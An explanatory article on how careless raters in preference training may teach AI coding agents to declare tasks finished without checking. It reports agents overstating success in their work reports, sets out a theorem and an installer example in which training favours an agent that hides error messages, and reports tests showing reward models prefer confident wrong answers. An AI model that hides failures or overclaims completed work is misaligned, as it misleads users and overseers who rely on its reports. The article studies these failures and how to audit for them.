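# Low-effort raters and the reward for looking finished: how feedback can teach AI models to stop before checking

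## What satisficing, preference training and premature closure are

Companies that build AI models train them partly on people's judgments. A rater, who may be a paid worker or an ordinary user, compares two outputs from a model and records which is better. Training then makes outputs of the preferred kind more likely. The method works to the extent that raters' judgments match the quality of the outputs. A rater who doesn't check an output can judge it only by how it looks, and unfinished work can look finished.

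Someone asks two coding agents, models that edit files and run commands to carry out a programming task, to add a field for an extra network address to a web form. The first agent edits the form, never runs the program, and reports, "All done, everything works." The second makes the same edits, then reports that the form loads and the existing tests pass, but that it has not tried saving an address. Both have missed that the database has no column for the new address. A rater who tries to save an address will find the fault in both versions and has good reason to prefer the second report, which identified the untested step. A rater with two minutes and forty more comparisons waiting might prefer the first report because the job looks finished, or the second because it is longer and more specific and so seems more diligent.

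*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), an analysis of 20,574 coding sessions, describes a session in which a developer asked an agent to re-verify a task item by item. The agent replied that all ten items were in place and that the feature worked from end to end. The developer's next message was a database error about a missing column.

Such reports are common. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) classifies 235 of the unfaithful claims in agents' reports, or 69.3%, as overstated success. In one case, an agent passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had uploaded its changes to a different branch from the one the project was waiting to merge. A rater who saw 225 passing tests would have had little reason to look further. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), agents left at least one required file unread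 in 67.9% of runs. Depending on the model, 59% to 96% of the incomplete runs ended in a report that claimed a complete review or didn't mention the unread files.

These figures show that models overclaim, meaning they report work or results that their own record does not support. The figures do not identify the cause. Careless rating is one possible cause, and the argument for it starts with a theory about how people decide when to stop thinking.

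### Satisficing

The economist Herbert Simon used the word "satisficing" for choosing an option that is good enough. In a Nobel lecture, Simon (1978) described it as a rule for ending a search. A person decides how good an option ought to be, looks at options as they turn up, and takes the first one that meets that standard. The person doesn't have to list every option or estimate what more searching would bring. With experience, the standard rises where good options are plentiful and falls where they are scarce. Simon did not mean the term as a criticism. Satisficing lets people make decisions with limited time and information, so a rater who satisfices need not be lazy or dishonest.

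The same lecture describes a case that fits rating even better than the stopping rule does. In 1934–35 Simon studied Milwaukee's playgrounds, which the school board and the public works department ran together. The two managers seemed to agree on what the playgrounds were for, yet they kept fighting over how to split the money between maintenance and play supervision. Neither could measure how a dollar spent on either one served the common purpose, so one fell back on the nearer goal of a green, well-kept space and the other on supervised play. Simon concluded that when people can't connect a goal to the actions in front of them, they judge by a lesser goal that they can connect. Raters often can't judge whether work is correct, but they can easily see a tidy summary with every item ticked off.

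*Satisficing* (Krosnick and Alwin, 1987) brought the idea to survey research. It used a 1980 American survey that asked about a third of its 1,468 respondents to rate how important thirteen qualities, such as honesty and good manners, are in a child. Almost 10% of those asked gave all thirteen the same rating, and another 10.9% did so for all but one or two. People with less education varied their ratings less (the correlation between education and variation was 0.25). Parents presumably cared more about the topic, but they varied their ratings no more than anyone else. Krosnick and Alwin had not expected this from the theory.

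For anyone who collects ratings, their most useful finding is that such answers can change a study's conclusions. Earlier research had found that people who prize self-direction in children tend not to prize conformity. In the full sample, that negative correlation was only −0.12. As Krosnick and Alwin dropped respondents who rated nearly everything alike, it strengthened to as much as −0.47. Some of that shift may be an artefact, because keeping only people with varied ratings itself pushes ratings apart, and a few respondents may sincerely value all thirteen qualities equally. Still, the low-effort answers here added bias as well as noise, making the two values look less opposed.

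Krosnick (1991), in *Response strategies for coping with the cognitive demands of attitude measures*, turned this into a general theory that some people settle for a satisfactory answer when the best one would take substantial mental effort. The theory builds on a model that splits answering into four steps. The table lists these steps for a survey respondent and the equivalent steps for a rater.

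| Step | Person answering a survey | Rater judging a coding agent's work |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehension | Understands the question and the answer choices | Understands the task, the rating question and both outputs |
| Retrieval | Searches memory for relevant information | Opens the changed files, runs the code, looks up what the outputs assert |
| Integration | Combines the information into an answer | Weighs what the checks turned up |
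| Mapping | Fits the answer to one of the choices | Turns the verdict into "A is better" or a point on a scale |

In weak satisficing, a person goes through all four steps of answering a question but does them carelessly, so they settle for the first acceptable choice or agree with what the question asserts. In strong satisficing, the person skips steps, most often recalling relevant information and combining it into a judgment, and gives every item the same score, says "don't know" or picks at random.

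Choosing at random and choosing on a superficial impression damage training data in different ways. Random choices favour neither output, so the noise averages out with enough labels. A rater who reads only the closing message of each output and picks the better-sounding one introduces a consistent bias, and more labels of the same kind only make that bias look better established.

Krosnick also gave a rule for when to expect satisficing:

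P(satisficing) = a₁(task difficulty) / [a₂(ability) × a₃(motivation)]

The a's are weights. Satisficing becomes more likely as the task gets harder, and less likely as the person's ability and motivation rise. Because the factors compound, doubling the difficulty and halving the motivation makes the ratio four times as large. The ratio can exceed one, so it makes more sense as a description of whether each factor raises or lowers the likelihood of satisficing than as a probability to compute.

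*Satisficing in Surveys* (Roberts and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 141 journal articles published between 1987 and 2015. Task difficulty had a statistically significant effect in 58 of the 78 articles that examined it, motivation in 39 of 57 and ability in 39 of 64. There is less support for the claim that these factors compound. Of the 64 articles that looked at more than one factor, only half reported an interaction. Thirty-two of the 141 articles found no main effect of any kind, and some significant effects ran against the theory. Agreeing with assertions is the survey habit closest to accepting an agent's word that the job is done, and results for it were more mixed than for picking an option because of its place in the list. The article counts don't measure the size of the effects, so the rule seems a decent guide to where trouble is likely but a poor basis for predicting how much there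 will be.

### How rating resembles a survey, and how it differs

Krosnick's respondents were answering questions about their own opinions, so his theory may not apply to people judging a machine's work. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024) argue in *Position* that much of it does. A labelling task looks like a web survey, with a prompt, some answer choices and a button for the next screen. Both can ask about facts or opinions, and both depend on people who could answer carefully but may prefer to answer quickly.

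They also point out that a survey asks many different questions and ends when the questions run out, whereas a labelling task repeats nearly the same question, often for as long as the person chooses to continue. Raters might improve with practice, or they might get bored and start satisficing. In one experiment that Eckman and colleagues describe, people who were flagging hateful or offensive tweets flagged fewer as they went along, but the experiment's design made it impossible to tell why.

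Survey respondents also mostly answer questions about themselves, while raters judge something outside themselves. Preference questions fall in between, since "which answer is more helpful?" is partly a matter of taste. This second difference probably matters more when raters judge agents' work. A survey respondent who skimps on retrieval saves a few seconds of remembering, while a rater who does so may save half an hour of installing software and reading code, so the temptation is much larger. But a rater's verdict is easier to check than a private opinion, because somebody else can run the program and find out whether the rater was right.

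Two of the survey habits that Eckman and colleagues review seem especially relevant to confident endings, where a model states without qualification that its answer is right or its work is complete. First, when a labelling tool displays a suggested answer and asks whether it is correct, people can come to trust the suggestion and miss its errors. A model that ends with "Everything works" is in effect giving the rater a suggested answer about its own work. The second habit is motivated misreporting, in which survey respondents learn that a "yes" brings follow-up questions and some start answering "no" to finish faster. Raters would likewise learn to report fewer errors if a rating form demanded a written explanation only when they marked an output as wrong.

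Much of this is argument by analogy. Eckman and colleagues present their points about labelling as hypotheses. They saw fundamental gaps in the research, although researchers had already tested some of these hypotheses on labels, including those on screen layout and "don't know" options.

### Preference training

A careless survey answer distorts a statistic. A careless rating goes on to shape a model, in three steps.

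In the first step of preference training, a rater sees a request and two outputs and records which output is better. This record is called a preference label.

In the second step, developers train a reward model, a separate model that reads an output and returns a number for how good it is. They can't ask raters for that number directly, because one person's seven is another's five. They infer it from the choices, usually with a formula that carries the names of the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry:

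P(raters prefer A to B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))]

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two outputs, and exp is the exponential function. The chance that raters prefer A depends only on A's score minus B's. Equal scores give a 50% chance, a one-point lead for A gives about 73%, and a two-point lead gives about 88%. Developers adjust the reward model until its scores make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

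The formula has no term for whether the rater checked, so a label that took forty minutes of testing counts the same as one that took ten seconds. If raters pick the confident ending in 60% of pairs that are otherwise equal, the best-fitting scores put that ending about 0.4 points ahead, whatever the raters' reasons.

The third step is optimisation. The model writes outputs, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Developers usually subtract a penalty, weighted by β, for drifting too far from the starting model. In the mathematical ideal, training multiplies the odds of one output over another by exp(score gap / β). With a gap of 0.4 and a β of 0.1, the odds grow more than fiftyfold, so a model that ended confidently half the time before training would do so about 98% of the time afterwards. Real training runs don't reach the ideal, and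 β varies, but the arithmetic shows why even a slight bias in the labels matters. Some methods skip the reward model and train the model directly on the labels, and the common ones rest on the same formula.

Paid raters still supply many of the labels, and some have professional training for the harder subjects. Users supply some when a chat product offers thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons or asks which of two answers they prefer. Developers also get many labels from AI judges, which are models that score outputs against written instructions. By Krosnick's rule, these sources should differ in how likely they are to satisfice. Users have a stake in the answer but no obligation to rate it carefully. Paid raters are obliged to be careful, but they often have no use for the answer themselves. An AI judge doesn't get tired, but if it sees only the closing message and can't open files or run code,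 it can't check the work any better than a rushed human rater.

Labels are not the only training signal. For programming and mathematics, developers also reward outputs that pass automatic tests or match a known answer. This should favour correct work, but testing code doesn't check whether the model's report on the code is accurate. *Not Until the Evidence Says So* (2026) cites work by Kalai and colleagues for the point that right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing over admitting ignorance. A model could therefore learn to sound more certain than it should even without careless raters.

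### Premature closure

The term for stopping too soon comes from research on doctors' mistakes. *Diagnostic error in internal medicine* (2005) examined one hundred cases of diagnostic error, ninety of which involved injury, including 33 deaths. Errors in thinking contributed to 74% of the cases, and problems with the system around the doctor, such as poor communication, to 65%. The single most common cause was premature closure, which the study defines as failing to keep considering reasonable alternatives after reaching an initial diagnosis. Faulty or inadequate knowledge was uncommon. The doctors mostly knew enough to get it right, but they stopped looking. (The study started from known errors, so it can't say how often stopping early turns out fine.)

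An experiment in *Premature closure underlies bias in medical diagnosis in students* suggests how this happens. Medical students diagnosed twelve written cases, some of which contained a striking but misleading finding. This finding lowered accuracy wherever it appeared. When it came early, students also spent less time on the case, as though they considered the matter settled. When it came at the end, they made more errors without reading any faster, so haste can't be the whole explanation. A rater who reads an agent's "all complete" message before looking at anything else is in much the same position as the students who saw the misleading finding early.

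Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, applied the term to language models and measured the problem in medical answers. They define it as committing to an answer or a recommendation when it would be safer to ask, abstain, refer the matter on or refuse. That definition suits a question with missing information. An agent can often get the information by running the program or reading the file. For agents, *Not Until the Evidence Says So* treats deciding whether to close a case as a separate skill, with "not closed" among the possible correct outcomes. Premature closure can be defined for both situations as committing to an answer, or declaring a task done, before the available evidence supports it.

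Premature closure differs from overclaiming. An agent that stops halfway and says which half is missing has closed prematurely but has not overclaimed. The opposite of both is a verified output, one whose claims someone or something has checked and which states what was and was not checked. The second agent in the opening example came close to producing one.

### The claim in four links

The suspicion that low-effort rating teaches models to stop before checking joins these ideas into a chain, and any of its links could break.

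1. Raters often do not check. Krosnick's rule gives a reason to expect this for long agent tasks, where checking is hard and the rater has little riding on the result. How often raters really check is a matter for measurement.
2. Unchecked judgments favour confident endings. Carelessness alone isn't enough here, because random choices would only add noise. The careless choices have to lean towards the output that announces success.
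3. The reward model learns this preference. It will pick up a consistent lean in the labels unless labels from raters who did check pull hard enough the other way.
4. Training turns the preference into behaviour. The milder result would be a change of wording, in which the model does the same work and describes it with more assurance. In the worse one the model also does less checking, because checks take effort, sometimes turn up bad news, and earn nothing from a rater who never looks.

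## How much checking it takes before verified work wins

Suppose some raters check the work and the rest judge it by appearance. Whether verified work or work that only looks finished gets better ratings depends on the size of each group and how strongly each group prefers one over the other. A small model with hypothetical numbers illustrates the trade-off.

### A model with three numbers

A rater compares a verified output with a confident one, which announces success and reports no checks. Three probabilities settle the outcome:

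- e, the checking rate, is the chance that the rater tests the outputs' claims.
- v is the chance that a rater who checks prefers the verified output.
- q is the chance that a rater who doesn't check prefers the confident output.

The verified output can win with a rater who checks or with one who doesn't, so:

P(verified wins) = e·v + (1 − e)(1 − q)

This exceeds one half when e(v − ½) is larger than (1 − e)(q − ½), that is, when the checkers' pull towards the verified output outweighs the non-checkers' pull towards the confident one. Solving for e gives the threshold:

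e > (q − ½) / [(v − ½) + (q − ½)]

The threshold matters only if q is above one half. If hurried raters prefer the verified output because its report is longer and more specific, it wins no matter how few raters check, as long as those who do check prefer it too.

Suppose the verified output is right 90% of the time and the confident one 60%, independently of each other. Then only the verified output is right in 36% of pairs, and only the confident one in 6%. The other 58% are ties, and in nearly all of these both outputs are right. If checkers always pick the correct output when only one is correct, and split the ties evenly, v is 0.36 + 0.29 = 0.65. If non-checkers pick the confident output 70% of the time, q is 0.7, and the threshold is 0.20 / (0.15 + 0.20), or about 57%. Raters would have to check more than half of all comparisons before verified work won most of them, even though it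 is right far more often.

At a checking rate of 20%, the verified output wins 37% of comparisons. Even when it is the only correct output, it wins 44%, because it gets every checker's vote but only 30% of non-checkers' votes.

The threshold depends heavily on how checkers choose when they find both outputs correct. They might reward the verified output for reporting what was tested, or they might favor the output with the confident ending, as raters who don't check do.

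| q | Checkers give ties to the verified output | Checkers split ties evenly | Checkers lean like non-checkers on ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 19% | 40% | 52% |
| 0.7 | 31% | 57% | 85% |
| 0.8 | 41% | 67% | never |
| 0.9 | 48% | 73% | never |

*Checking rate above which the verified output wins most comparisons*

"Never" means the verified output loses even if every rater checks, because there are so many ties. So besides checking for correctness, raters need a reason to prefer the report that describes what was tested.

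The Bradley-Terry formula turns these win rates into rewards. A 37% win rate puts the verified output about 0.53 points behind. At a checking rate of 80%, it wins 58% of comparisons and leads by about 0.32 points. Optimisation exaggerates both gaps. In the idealised training described earlier, with β at 0.1 and a model that starts out writing both kinds of output equally often, verified outputs would fall below 1% of the total in the first case and rise to about 96% in the second.

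### Why more labels may not help

An obvious objection is that careless labels are just noise, which averages out. Some researchers do model careless raters as choosing at random. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, give each user an attentiveness level η between 0 and 1. If an attentive person would prefer output A with probability p, this user prefers it with probability

½ + η(p − ½)

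At η = 0, the user's choice is a fair coin toss. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) likewise treats an annotator with no commitment to the task as labeling at random.

Setting q to one half turns the checking-rate model into Cai and Li's formula. If only 20% of raters check, the verified output wins 53% of comparisons and leads by 0.12 reward points, compared with 0.62 if everyone checked. Random carelessness shrinks the gap by four fifths but doesn't reverse it, so a large enough set of labels would still show that raters prefer verified work.

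Collecting more labels does not correct a bias that many raters share. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, model such a bias in raters under strain from distressing material. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for preference training.) If a fraction f of judgments come from raters whose preference has shifted by δ, the overall preference moves from p₀ to p₀ + fδ. They offer this as a hypothesis with illustrative values and have no measurements of strained raters, but the algebra works for any cause of the shift. In the example here, non-checkers supply 80% of the judgments and are 35 percentage points less likely than checkers to pick the verified output, which lowers its win rate from 65% to 37%.

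The raters don't have to influence one another for this to happen. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk distinguish the size of a lean from the correlation between raters' judgments. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200 and the correlation within each group is 0.1, they provide only as much information as about 48 independent raters. This makes the estimate of the lean less certain but doesn't change the lean.

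Taking a majority vote makes matters worse, because it amplifies whatever individual raters already tend to do. If five independent raters each have a 37% chance of picking the verified output, the majority picks it only about 27% of the time. When only the verified output is correct, voting lowers its chance of winning from 44% to 39%. Voting helps only when each rater is right more often than not. If the careless raters chose at random, voting would raise the verified output's overall win rate from 53% to about 56%.

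So the objection depends on whether q is above one half. One reason to doubt it is that laziness by itself doesn't favour either output. *Bias in the Loop* (2025), on how people review AI-suggested labels, assumes that annotators drift towards whichever answer saves them work, and that no answer should be favoured when all take the same effort. Clicking "A is better" takes no more effort than clicking "B is better". Unless the form requires an explanation for only one of the choices, any lean has to come from how the outputs look. Whether raters do prefer confident-sounding outputs is an empirical question.

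Even when raters really do favour one kind of answer, the reward model doesn't always learn that preference in the way the win rate suggests. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse the same path from labels to rewards in the case of sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with a user's mistaken belief. Only comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one can create a reward gap between them. If the raters' choices fit the reward model's formula, the sign of the average gap depends on the average log-odds across those comparisons (the logarithm of one answer's chance of winning divided by the other's). Pairs in which one answer is much more likely to win therefore count for more than they do in the win rate.

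Imagine ten equally common pairs. In nine of them, raters pick the confident output 60% of the time. In the tenth, they pick the verified one 99% of the time, perhaps because the confident output visibly crashes. The confident output wins 54% of all comparisons, yet the verified one's reward is slightly higher on average, by about 0.09 points. A few failures that nearly everyone notices could therefore offset a mild preference for confident outputs in the other pairs. The 20% example has no such lopsided pairs, and averaging the log-odds gives nearly the same gap as before (0.54 instead of 0.53).

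### When raters see only part of what happened

In the checking-rate model, the two outputs are fixed. But training also changes which outputs the agent produces, because it can learn to produce whatever looks best to the rater. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) proves a result about where this leads when raters see only part of what the agent did.

In their setup, the agent's work is a sequence of states of the world, and each sequence has a true value. The rater sees only observations, such as a log file, and different sequences can produce the same log. The rater assigns a probability to each sequence that could have produced the log, and values the log at the probability-weighted average of those sequences' values. Raters more often choose the log they value more highly, following the same formula that the reward model uses. The developer trains the agent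 as though the raters had seen everything, so the agent learns to maximise apparent value, which may not be true value.

Lang and colleagues define two kinds of mistake and two kinds of bad behaviour. A policy here is an agent's rule for choosing what to do.

- **Overestimation error** is the amount by which the apparent value exceeds the true value, or zero if it doesn't.
- **Underestimation error** is the amount by which the true value exceeds the apparent value, or zero if it doesn't.
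- **Deceptive inflation** means that a policy looks better to the rater than some reference policy does, and has a higher average overestimation error.
- **Overjustification** means that a policy has a lower average underestimation error than the reference, but is truly worse. The agent has paid too much to make its good work visible.

The theorem compares the policy that looks best to raters with the one that is truly best. If the first is not truly best and the second does not look best, then the first must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

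The proof uses the fact that, for any policy, apparent value minus true value equals average overestimation minus average underestimation. The trained policy has a higher apparent value and a lower true value than the truly best policy, so this difference must be larger for the trained policy. That requires more overestimation, less underestimation, or both. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) restates the result as a minimum size for the rater's error, which must favour the inferior policy by at least as much as the true value lost by choosing it over the best one.

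The theorem doesn't establish how often training results in an inferior policy. It assumes that the same events always produce the same observations and that training can learn from unlimited comparisons. The definitions don't require intent, so an agent can meet the one for deceptive inflation without planning to deceive.

#### The installer that hides its errors

Lang and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that installs graphics drivers and then CUDA, a package for running computations on graphics cards. After installing the drivers, the agent can stop, try to install CUDA with normal logging, or try to install it with error messages discarded. A successful installation appears in the log either way. If the installation fails and the error messages were discarded, the log shows only the drivers, as it would if the agent had stopped.

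To fill in their values, suppose hiding a failure carries a small penalty of one point. Suppose also that a rater who sees a drivers-only log thinks the agent is equally likely to have stopped or to have hidden a failure.

| What happened | True value | What the log shows | Value to the rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent stopped after the drivers | 1 | Drivers only | −2 |
| CUDA installed | 11 | Drivers and CUDA | 11 |
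| CUDA failed, error shown | −4 | Drivers and an error | −4 |
| CUDA failed, error hidden | −5 | Drivers only | −2 |

If CUDA installs successfully half the time, trying with normal logging is worth 3.5 points on average, and the rater also estimates 3.5. Trying with hidden errors is worth only 3.0, but the rater estimates 4.5. Training therefore selects the policy that hides errors. This is deceptive inflation, because the rater overestimates that policy by 1.5 points on average.

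The rater in this example is already fairly suspicious. If the penalty for hiding a failure is r points, hiding it is rewarded more than showing it whenever the rater's suspicion is below 5/(5 + r), which is 83% for a one-point penalty. At that penalty, the rater has to be nearly convinced of a cover-up before a missing message looks worse than a visible error, because a missing message doesn't always mean that something failed.

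More suspicion can cause the opposite problem, because a rater who distrusts reports without checking them can punish an agent for sensibly stopping. Say CUDA has only a 10% chance of installing, and the rater is 90% sure that a drivers-only log conceals a failure. The right decision is to stop, which is worth 1 point but looks like −4.4 to the rater. Attempting the install with errors visible is worth −2.5, and the rater sees it that way too. Training therefore selects an attempt that will probably fail, which is an example of overjustification. The rater prefers the attempt because the visible error shows that the agent isn't hiding anything.

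Lang and colleagues ran the training with a simulated rater, and in the installer example the agent switched behaviour at the point their formula predicts. That confirms the mathematics but doesn't show that people form beliefs as the simulated rater does. When they also gave the learning step exactly what the rater had seen and believed, it produced the truly best policy in three of four simulated cases. In the case with even odds and even suspicion, the agent still hid errors. A successful installation looks the same with or without error hiding, so the labels don't show whether the rater minds error hiding itself.

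### Declining to look and being unable to look

A rater who could open the files but reads only the closing message is, for that judgment, in the same position as a rater who has no access to them. Both base their labels only on the part they saw and must guess at the rest. Li and colleagues treat the distinction as minor, writing that evaluators may lack the time as well as the capacity to assess everything an agent did. On that reading, the theorem applies to any rater whose checking habit is fixed, such as one who never looks past the final message or one who always reads the log but never runs the program.

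The comparison fits less well for raters who check sometimes. A rater who checks 20% of the time may see the same work in full on one occasion and almost none of it on another. Lang and colleagues note that their argument about what the reward model learns doesn't carry over to such random observations. The theorem therefore covers raters who always or never check. For those in between, the checking-rate model is the better guide, though it proves much less.

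Another difference is that their installer affects the log only through what happens on the computer. They deliberately leave out agents that tell the rater how things went, such as one that manages someone's savings and falsely says the money is growing. A confident ending is this kind of message. That could make the problem worse, since writing "everything works" is easier than suppressing an error. But an honest agent can also write "I stopped after the drivers", which the installer can't do, and this clears up the ambiguity if the rater believes it.

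Whether and where a rater checks may depend on what the output says. If a report says the model never tried saving an address, the rater knows where to test. Raters might then find faults mainly in candid reports and miss them in reports that claim everything works. Lang and colleagues' rater can't choose where to look, and the checking-rate model has only one e for the whole comparison, so neither captures this effect. If it happens, verified work would need a higher checking rate to win than the formula gives.

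Unwillingness to check is also easier to fix than lack of access. A developer can ask an unwilling rater to look at the files, pay for the time or make the files easier to open, but none of these measures helps a rater who has no access.

### What someone would have to measure

To apply the formula to a real collection of labels, someone has to measure e, v and q, and the labels alone aren't enough to work them out. The 37% win rate above came from raters who check a fifth of the time. It could equally come from raters who never check and pick the confident output 63% of the time. Cai and Li have the same problem, because a fully attentive user who faces a 60% preference produces the same labels as a user with attentiveness 0.2 who faces a unanimous one. They need outside information about the true preference to tell the two apart.

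Measuring e requires a record of what raters did. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) used mouse tracking to follow what annotators read while they compared outputs. They were more likely to reread the response they chose than the one they rejected, which they often didn't finish. The study suggests that some rereading serves to confirm a choice. A measure of e based on reading time could also count a rater as a careful checker for reading "all tests pass" three times without running any tests.

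To estimate v, a developer needs pairs of one verified and one confident output, with known correctness, and raters who definitely checked them. The share of ties should match the real task because the threshold depends heavily on it. Estimating q requires similar pairs and raters who definitely didn't check. Comparing people who happened to check with people who didn't could mislead, because the checkers may be more skilled or have had easier tasks. Randomly assigning raters to check the work or judge it from the closing message would avoid most of this bias.

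An average checking rate above the threshold can also hide a type of task on which verified work usually loses. Suppose 70% of comparisons involve short tasks, which raters check 80% of the time, and 30% involve long ones, which they check 10% of the time. The overall checking rate is 59%, just above the threshold in the worked example. If v and q are the same for both, verified work wins 58% of the short comparisons but only about a third of the long ones. A developer who wants to know what a model will learn from the labels on long tasks has to measure all three quantities on those tasks.

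## Auditing labels and reward models for a preference for confident endings

The checking-rate threshold matters only if raters who don't check prefer the confident output. A developer can test for this preference by taking outputs already known to be right or wrong, rewriting only the ending, and seeing whether the scores change. The same test works on human raters, on the reward model trained on their labels, and on AI judges.

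### Changing only the ending

The audit starts with finished work that somebody has already checked, some of it right and some of it wrong. Each piece gets three versions that differ only in their endings. For the web form in the opening example, a plain ending might be "The form now saves the extra address." A hedged ending might be "I think the form now saves the extra address, but I'm not certain", and an emphatic one might be "The form now definitely saves the extra address, with no problems at all." The plain and emphatic endings both count as confident because neither expresses doubt. The endings should be about equally long, since many scorers react to length, and in paired comparisons each version should come first half the time.

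Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, give the order in which a sound scorer should rank plain and hedged answers:

| Place | Work | Wording | Why it belongs there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right | Plain | Correct and easy to act on |
| 2 | Right | Hedged | Correct, with needless doubt |
| 3 | Wrong | Hedged | Mistaken, but warns the reader to check |
| 4 | Wrong | Plain | Mistaken, with no warning |

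A preference for unhedged answers is acceptable when both answers are right. When both are wrong, it is a fault because it teaches a model to hide its doubts when it is mistaken. The worst result is a preference for an unhedged wrong answer over a hedged right one, because wording has then outweighed correctness.

This order assumes that the scorer can tell right from wrong. A rater who can't may have some reason to mark hedges down. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that language models' hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and their unhedged answers 40.2%. But 75.3% of the wrong answers contained no hedge, so a rater who relied on hedges to find errors would miss most of them. Penalizing hedges in training labels can also remove this clue, because the model can drop the hedge and keep the error.

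For agents' work, a fourth ending is worth adding that states exactly what hasn't been tested, such as "The form loads, but I haven't tried saving an address." Verified outputs contain statements like this. The studies below mostly use vague hedges such as "I'm not sure", so we can learn little from them about how scorers treat more precise statements.

A small preference takes many judgments to detect. If raters pick the plain ending 60% of the time, about 200 independent judgments give a four-in-five chance of detecting the preference at the usual 5% significance level. If they pick it 53% of the time, the same chance of detection requires about 2,200.

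### What human raters reward

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, varied the tone of whole answers. They collected 1,500 outputs from language models given hidden instructions to respond, for example, "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively" or in a cautious and uncertain way. One group of crowdworkers marked errors, a second rated overall quality and a third rated how assertive each output sounded. The researchers also checked 300 of the outputs themselves for comparison.

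The crowdworkers generally missed factual errors, missing more in assertive outputs and fewer in cautious ones. They reported more factual errors in cautious outputs than in ordinary ones, although the researchers had found fewer in the cautious ones. Ratings of assertiveness and quality had a correlation of 0.68, but this could be because assertiveness raised the quality ratings or because better answers sounded more assertive.

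The instructions changed more than tone. Under the cautious instruction, the models refused to answer 24% of the time, up from 3.5%. Hosking and colleagues excluded refusals from their main analysis, but the remaining cautious answers also tended to be shorter and so contained fewer statements that could be wrong. Comparing the crowdworkers' verdicts with the researchers' own partly controls for these differences, but changing only one sentence at the end of an answer would be a cleaner test.

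In an earlier experiment in the same paper, the researchers included answers that belonged to a different request. Raters marked these down more than 97% of the time, so nearly all of them were reading the answers. But a rater can notice this mismatch without checking any facts. Raters agreed much less about factual errors than about refusals (0.64 against 0.94 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement), and factual errors lowered overall quality ratings far less than refusals did.

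In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) looked for a preference for confidence in labels that developers had already used. They counted hedges and emphatic phrases in four preference datasets behind an open reward model. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the chosen ones, so about 53% of the hedged texts were rejected ones.

Emphasis didn't help either. Emphatic phrases appeared in 2.95% of rejected texts and 2.72% of chosen ones, so texts containing them lost about 52% of the time. In direct comparisons, raters chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than emphatic ones. They chose plain texts 9% more often than emphatic ones. The raters' slight bias against hedging may partly reflect hedged answers being worse, because the datasets don't control for correctness.

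A preference for plain wording can still favour overconfidence, because readers take a plain statement as a sign of certainty. Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people the opening words of an AI's answers to hard trivia questions and asked whether they would rely on each answer or look it up. People relied on plain openings nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on emphatic ones, but on hedged openings only about 10% of the time. An agent can therefore discourage checking just by leaving out its doubts, even if it never writes "definitely".

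Hedges can lose approval even when they are useful. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), people judged an AI worker's turns in a joint task. Adding hedges to wrong turns cut acceptance from 59% to 34%, which is what a good warning should do. But if a developer used acceptance as the reward, training would penalise the worker for giving that warning. When the worker chose where to hedge, it sometimes hedged correct turns, and acceptance of those fell from 87% to 49%, although there were only 13 of them.

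The human evidence is mixed. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) added hedges or emphasis to answers of known correctness and found that human judges still went by correctness. However, the researchers had filtered their paired examples so that people could clearly tell right from wrong. Wording may matter less when correctness is easy to see, which would make long agent tasks more vulnerable than short factual questions.

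### What reward models reward

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) directly tested whether reward models prefer confident endings. They added a line such as "Confidence: 9" to answers from RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs in which one answer is marked as better. They then compared two versions of each answer, one with a confidence score from 7 to 10 and one with a score from 0 to 3. The reward models consistently gave higher rewards to the version with the higher confidence score, even for answers that the benchmark marked as worse. When the worse answer had a high confidence score and the better answer had a low one, the models ranked the worse answer first much more often than they did without the scores.

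Fein and colleagues tested how hedging in ordinary language affects the scores of five reward models, including Skywork-Llama-8B, the top model on the RewardBench2 leaderboard. They used about 27,000 test questions from four datasets covering school mathematics, reasoning and general knowledge. Each answer began with either "The answer is" or "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". Because the hedge came at the start, the test doesn't strictly measure a preference for confident endings.

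| Reward model | Hedged wrong beats plain wrong | Hedged right beats plain wrong | Accuracy lost when the right answer is hedged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 1–10% | 27–67% | 27.1 points |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 3–24% | 47–63% | 23.1 points |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 2–10% | 24–32% | 30.6 points |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 6–63% | 35–78% | 22.6 points |
| DeBERTa (older) | 27–39% | 32–46% | 9.4 points |

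*Results from Fein and colleagues; ranges run across the four datasets*

A sound scorer would prefer the hedged version of a wrong answer, but all five models preferred the plain version overall. Among the twenty combinations of model and dataset, the only exception was AllenAI-Llama-8B on PlausibleQA, a set of questions with plausible wrong answers, where the hedged version won 62.6% of the time.

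Hedging the right answer lowered accuracy by an average of 22.6 percentage points. The paper writes this as 22.6%, but the five losses in the last column average 22.6 points. On school mathematics, the top-ranked model scored a hedged right answer above an unhedged wrong one only 26.5% of the time. A model trained on those scores would usually get a higher score for a confident wrong answer than for a hedged right one. DeBERTa had less accuracy to lose, which makes its loss look mild. In a separate test on mathematics problems, it picked the correct solution only 49.5% of the time.

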